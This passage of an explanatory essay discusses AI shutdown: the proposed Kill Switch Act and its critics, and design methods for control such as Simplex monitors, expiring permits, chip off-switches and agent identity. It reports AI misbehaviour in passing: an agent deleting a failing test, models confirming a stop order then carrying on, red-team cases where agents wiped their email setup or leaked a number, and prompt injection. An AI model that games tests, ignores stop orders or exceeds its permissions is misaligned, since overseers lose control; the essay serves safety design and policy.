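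Supporters of Reps. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill include five groups that campaign on AI policy: the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they argue that no law now guarantees that a company can shut down its own model. The AI Policy Network compares the bill to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. The sponsors also cite the Fable order, in which the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" because it had nothing better.

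Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* also reports his worry that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing to be safer. He fears that the law would put American developers at a disadvantage, because it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

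Thierer is probably right about speed, since the Secretary has to consult two other officials before issuing an order, and companies have 15 days to report an incident. But his objection applies to the government's order, not to the duty to build a switch, which a company could use without waiting for anyone. Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems.

His warning about abuse is harder to answer, because a government that can switch off a widely used information service could use that power against speech it dislikes. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and abandoned it partly for that reason. The bill includes some protection, such as reports to Congress and court review, which is more than Anthropic had in June. But the government could still use export controls as it did then, so an official who found the bill's limits inconvenient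 could use those controls instead.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the power, what it would shut off and when. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about when the power could be used. Read literally, the Act could treat a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code as a loss of control, because the agent has pursued a goal its developer didn't intend. A shutdown order would have to be proportionate, which should rule one out for something so small, but the Secretary would make the first judgement.

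It is also unclear how much else a shutdown would disrupt. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the risk for businesses that rely on a model. The bill tells officials writing the rules to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. It doesn't require the company or its customers to have a backup ready, and officials would have good reason to hesitate to order a shutdown if there were none.

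## Designing for control from the start

A law can require a company to have an off-switch, but the system may already be running by the time someone builds one. Many engineers therefore want designers to plan for control from the start. How a system's parts fit together determines where people can step in, what separates the system from its controls, and which safe state it can reach, and that structure is expensive to change later.

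From the 1950s, AT&T controlled long-distance calls on the American telephone network by sending tones down the same lines that carried people's voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz meant a line was free. Hobbyists discovered that they could make the tone themselves, in some cases with a toy whistle from a cereal box, and then call anywhere without paying. AT&T couldn't simply pick another tone, because equipment all over the country relied on this one. In 1976 it began moving the control signals onto a separate network, which took many years.

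The companion report on AI agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same argument, describing design as the stage at which basic decisions about a system's structure become "locked in". If the shopkeeper's agent logs in to his marketplaces under his name, they can't shut out the agent without shutting him out too. Giving the agent a separate identity then means changing every service it uses.

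### Brakes that came later

Railways show that the argument can be overstated. On early American freight trains, the driver whistled for brakes and men ran along the roofs of the cars to turn a brake wheel on each one. Continuous brakes, which the driver works from the locomotive through an air pipe, had existed since around 1870, but few freight cars had them. In 1893 Congress required enough of them on every interstate train that the driver, in the words Perez quotes, "can control its speed".

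When engineers tried air brakes on 50-car freight trains in 1886, the change in air pressure travelled down the pipe so slowly that the front cars braked while the rear ones were still running at full speed, and the rear cars slammed into them. George Westinghouse, who had invented the brake, redesigned its valves the next year so that each car passed the signal on faster. The legal deadline for fitting the brakes slipped from 1898 to 1900, but the railways did fit them.

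Adding brakes was easier because a workshop could equip one car at a time, and a train could stop reasonably well with brakes on only some of its cars. The law also solved an incentive problem. Railways constantly hauled one another's cars, so a company that paid for brakes gained little while its trains were full of other companies' cars without them. Britain's 1889 law covered only passenger trains, and many goods wagons belonged to collieries and traders. Some British freight trains still ran without continuous brakes in the 1980s.

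A more recent American retrofit was slower and cost more than $10 billion. A 2008 law required railways to install equipment that automatically stops a train before certain collisions and derailments. The deadline was 2015, but the railways didn't finish until the end of 2020.

People can add control later if they can find every unit, take it out of service and change it without changing everything it connects to. The owners of Chernobyl-type reactors and of the 737 MAX could do all three. Balancer's team could no longer change its older contracts, and Meta couldn't recall the copies of its LLaMA model. Designers who expect to lose the ability to find, withdraw or change a system have the strongest reason to build in control from the start.

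### Finding the unsafe commands

Designers first need to know what could go wrong, including when no part breaks. Leveson (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. The lander's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during descent, as was normal for them. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and commanded the engines to shut off. The command worked, but it came too early, and the lander crashed.

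Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the STAMP accident model and a method based on it for finding such problems in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what and what each controller can see. They then check each command for STAMP's four kinds of unsafe control action. Finally they look for causes and turn them into requirements. For a driverless taxi company's order to "stop the fleet", part of the result might look like this:

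| How the order could be unsafe | Example | Possible requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Traffic lights fail and cars pile up, but the manager's screen shows only a long list of routine requests | An alarm when an unusual share of the fleet is standing still, and a named person who can give the order alone |
| Somebody gives it when it causes danger | Cars on an elevated road stop in fast traffic | The order means "leave the traffic, then stop", and every car stores a map of places to do so |
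| It comes too late | The cars have already blocked one another | Stop orders don't wait behind requests for advice |
| It ends too soon | Power returns and the cars set off while firefighters are still in the street | Cars stay parked until somebody releases them, one district at a time |

Most of these requirements concern software, which a company can send to its cars overnight. But if stop orders need their own radio, the company will want the analysts to find that out before the factory has built 3,000 cars.

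STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so the company can't use it to decide which row to spend the most on. It also depends on the diagram, and a team that forgot to include the fire brigade would probably miss the last row. Leveson reports that carmakers use such methods widely and successfully, though she is describing her own approach.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) consider it unrealistic to list every risk of an autonomous system at the design stage. They describe a shift towards runtime assurance, which means checking the system while it operates. Designers still have to build in the checks, but they don't need to predict each fault.

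The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which it couldn't recover.

The monitor has to act early enough. Take a robot that balances on two wheels, with a tilt of *x* degrees that follows *x*′ = 3*x* + *u*, where *u* is the effect of the motors and time is in seconds. Suppose that the motors can recover from any tilt below 10 degrees and from nothing beyond. If the monitor checks every *h* seconds, it has to allow for a complex controller that pushes the wrong way with full force until the next check. It must therefore take over at a tilt of

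20*e*⁻³ʰ − 10

With checks every 0.05 seconds, the largest safe tilt is 7.2 degrees. With checks every 0.2 seconds, it is only 1 degree, and if the checks are more than 0.23 seconds apart, no tilt is safe. A balancing robot has to lean forward to speed up, so limiting it to the small tilts that are safe with slow checks makes it nearly useless.

Switching to a simple backup controller works only where that controller can do the essential part of the job. It can keep a robot upright, but nobody has a small, verified program that could take over from an AI agent halfway through changing a company's insurer. The closest substitute is a program that blocks the agent's next action and calls a person. The monitor that triggers the switch can also act wrongly if its sensors give it bad data, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

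### Separate channels and planned splits

A separate control network can fail along with the main one, as Facebook's did. Designers have to trace everything each network needs, including power, address servers, passwords and door locks, and then switch off the main network to see whether the control network still works.

The most complete separation is an air gap, meaning no connection at all. Leveson counts air gaps among the few basic security techniques that have been highly successful. An air gap also requires somebody to be on site to use the controls.

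AI agents have much the same weakness as the old telephone network. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so whoever writes the page can insert commands, which is called prompt injection. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Singapore's government recommends running an agent's kill switch on separate infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with. A malicious page might still mislead the agent, but it couldn't disable the switch.

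Designers can also limit how far a failure spreads by deciding in advance where a network should split. Suppose four towns lie along one power line. Between them they generate and use 1,100 megawatts:

| Town | Generates | Uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 300 |
| C | 400 | 250 |
| D | 100 | 250 |

If the line opens between B and C, both halves have exactly the power they need. If it opens between A and B, the other three towns are 200 megawatts short and have to cut off a quarter of their demand. Relays that react only to conditions on their own section of line will open wherever the trouble is.

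Software companies do something similar when they divide customers among separate copies of a service, so that one fault affects only some customers. Anthropic limits how many agents can run in one session and how far they can delegate work to other agents. The drawback is that separate parts can't share spare capacity, so each needs more of its own.

### Permission that expires

A stop order works only if it reaches the machine, whereas a machine with an expiring permit stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Suppose each machine renews its permit every 30 seconds, keeps trying if a renewal fails, and halts 90 seconds after its last successful renewal. A machine that loses contact will have renewed within the previous 30 seconds, so it runs for another 60 to 90 seconds. The operator stops the fleet by no longer issuing permits, which also halts machines she has lost track of,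 provided they can't get permits elsewhere.

The machines can't distinguish a decision to stop them from a fault in the service that issues the permits. An outage shorter than 60 seconds stops none of them. If their renewals are evenly spread, a 75-second outage stops half of them, and a 90-second outage stops them all, even those working properly.

If machines renew their permits every *R* seconds and each permit lasts *L* seconds, all the machines keep running through any outage shorter than *L* − *R* seconds, and a machine that loses contact runs for at most *L* seconds. Permits long enough to last through Facebook's six-hour outage would also let a runaway machine continue for six hours.

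Expiring permits raise other problems besides the choice of *L*. A service that renews every permit automatically will keep a faulty machine running, so somebody or something has to be able to refuse a renewal. A machine that can change its own clock can extend its own permit. A taxi whose permit expires on an elevated road should leave the road before it stops. After a long outage, all the machines ask for permits at once, which can overwhelm the service, much as expired leases overwhelmed Amazon's lease manager in October 2025. Engineers can reduce this overload by making each machine wait a random time before it tries again.

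### Stop drills

Drills reveal problems that don't appear in a design, such as an expired password or a manager who doesn't know the decision is hers. Facebook had long practised switching off whole data centres and regions. After the 2021 outage, its engineers credited these drills with helping them bring services back safely, but admitted they had never practised losing the backbone.

Drills can also limit the damage from shutting a system down. Google's internal service Chubby was so reliable that other teams wrote programs that couldn't cope without it. Its engineers began to switch it off briefly on purpose in any quarter when it had worked too well. If the company that takes orders for shops did the same for an hour every few months, the shops would have a reason to keep someone who can answer the phone. A real shutdown would then do less damage, so managers would have less reason to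 put it off.

A drill can go wrong, as the safety test at Chernobyl did. Companies therefore tend to begin by testing a small part of the system at a quiet hour, which shows little about how the whole system would behave under full load.

A useful drill for an AI agent would include looking for anything still running after someone has pressed stop. OpenAI's search for its own models in July 2026 would probably have been quicker if the company had rehearsed it.

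### Building control into AI agents

The simplest precaution with an agent is to give it narrow permissions. The shopkeeper could issue a key that works on one marketplace, allows price cuts of up to 20% and expires at midnight. Then an agent that goes wrong can do only limited damage, and a forgotten helper program loses its access at midnight. Developers also confine agents to closed-off computing environments, called sandboxes. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's argument that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, since an agent with unrestricted access to either can escape the limits on the other.

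Services also need to know which agent they are dealing with. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running agent. The identifier would link helper programs to the agent that created them and let a service block one agent without blocking the others. Existing login tokens can't do this across several services. Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, so that a bank could close its agent channel during an attack and keep serving people.

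With identifiers, Hugging Face might have known on the first day whom to call. But an agent that is breaking into a company has no reason to identify itself, so identifiers help against such agents only if services turn away any agent without one. To do that, services have to tell agents from people and ordinary software, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is hard. Attackers could also steal identifiers, or use them to pick out valuable targets. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, adds that an agent's behaviour can't serve as identification, because the same request may lead it to do different things each time. Standards bodies mostly give agents the kind of credentials that companies already issue to their own servers.

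An agent should also check who is giving it orders. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave several agents e-mail accounts and other tools and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher told an agent she didn't own a secret, then pressed it to delete her e-mail. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so after she confirmed the request twice, it reset its entire e-mail setup and locked itself out. Her message was still on the provider's server. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole e-mail that contained it. The study looked for examples of failure and didn't measure how often they happen.

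A digital signature can prove that an order comes from the owner, and including a number that is valid only once prevents an eavesdropper from reusing a recorded order. Having the agent's program check the signature is safer than leaving this to the model, because models have sometimes confirmed that a stop order was genuine and carried on anyway.

Some commands need less proof of authority than others. Anyone may press the red stop button on a factory machine, because doing so causes little harm and doesn't let a stranger restart it. Agents could work similarly. Many people could be allowed to pause an agent, while resuming it, deleting files or handing over control would require a signed order. A rival might abuse the ability to pause a shop's agent, so some agents would also need a limit on pausing.

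### Off-switches in chips

Designers can also build an off-switch into the chips that run AI models. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny circuits in every AI chip that each block an essential operation unless they have recently received a valid licence. Each circuit has an allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. A licence increases the allowance, each operation uses one unit, and that part of the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie chose permission that expires because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline and in an unknown location.

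To use stolen chips, a thief would have to disable most of the off-switch circuits on each chip without damaging it. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the chips' owners have time to restore a broken connection.

These circuits can't be added to existing chips. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware already in those chips, which would be quicker to introduce but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat.

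### What companies already use

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public documents on 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Their findings and the Singapore report of July 2026 give a rough picture of what is in use:

| Method | In use | Proposed or recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop or pause control | Documented for 20 of the 30 agents | Graduated steps, from slowing an agent down to a permanent stop |
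| Sandbox | Documented for 9 of the 30 | Protection for sensitive data in the hardware itself |
| Agent identity | Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offer it to customers, and ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests | A central register of agents, which Chinese regulators want |
| Undoing an agent's actions | Little documented use | Bundling actions so that people can reverse them together |
| Off-switch in chips | None | Petrie's circuits |

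Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them, although they act without supervision. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, while six agents made their traffic look like a person using Chrome.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test any of the agents, so some may have controls that their makers don't describe, and some documented controls may not work. The *Singapore Consensus* calls its findings on agents exploratory.

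### Lost performance and false stops

These safeguards can reduce performance. The verified controller makes the robot slower, narrow permissions make the agent interrupt its owner more often, and agents that accept shutdown may do less work. Sifakis and Harel say designers have to choose how to balance trustworthiness against performance. Leveson would give up a good deal of performance in systems that command nuclear weapons, using as little software as possible and no AI. A shopkeeper has much less to lose and can reasonably give performance more weight.

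False stops also matter more as a fleet grows. A safeguard that wrongly stops a machine once in ten years hardly matters to someone with a single machine, but a company with 3,000 machines would have 300 false stops a year. It could probably tolerate these because they would happen one at a time, but a fault in its permit service would stop all 3,000 machines at once.

### Who else could use the switch

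Designers also have to protect a switch from the wrong people. In Petrie's design, someone who stole the key for signing licences could run any chip that accepts it, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable those chips. Petrie recommends dividing signing power among several independent parties.

Suppose each party has a 5% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a separate 5% chance of losing it:

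| Keys needed to sign a licence | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the owners can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only one | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five keys protects against both dangers only if the parties are independent. If all five are agencies of one government, that government could order them all to refuse to sign, stopping the chips without explaining itself or needing an export law. Petrie leaves open who should decide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists this as an unanswered question, along with how to keep hackers or a misaligned AI from using an off-switch to shut down other systems.

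### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that people should rely so much on planning ahead. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. Because people predict badly, he argued, they waste much of their effort at anticipation on dangers that never arrive. If they allow nothing until somebody has proved it safe, they also lose the chance to learn from small mistakes.

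The history of stop devices partly supports his view. Westinghouse's brake became suitable for freight trains only after it had failed on one. The graphite on Chernobyl's control rods and the self-closing valves at Fukushima were part of the original designs, and both did harm in the accidents.

But trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. Wildavsky himself favoured anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. A general ability to stop a system is also largely a form of resilience, because people can use it against dangers that nobody predicted. Perez wants both approaches in law, with a duty to keep a working stop at every point where people can halt an agent, and fallbacks that don't depend on AI if the stop fails.

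Designers can also avoid making more of a system permanent than they have to. Petrie proposes wiring the key for checking licences permanently into the chip, so the chip's owner could not replace the authority behind the key if it turned out to be a bad choice. The length of a licence could still change from one week to the next.
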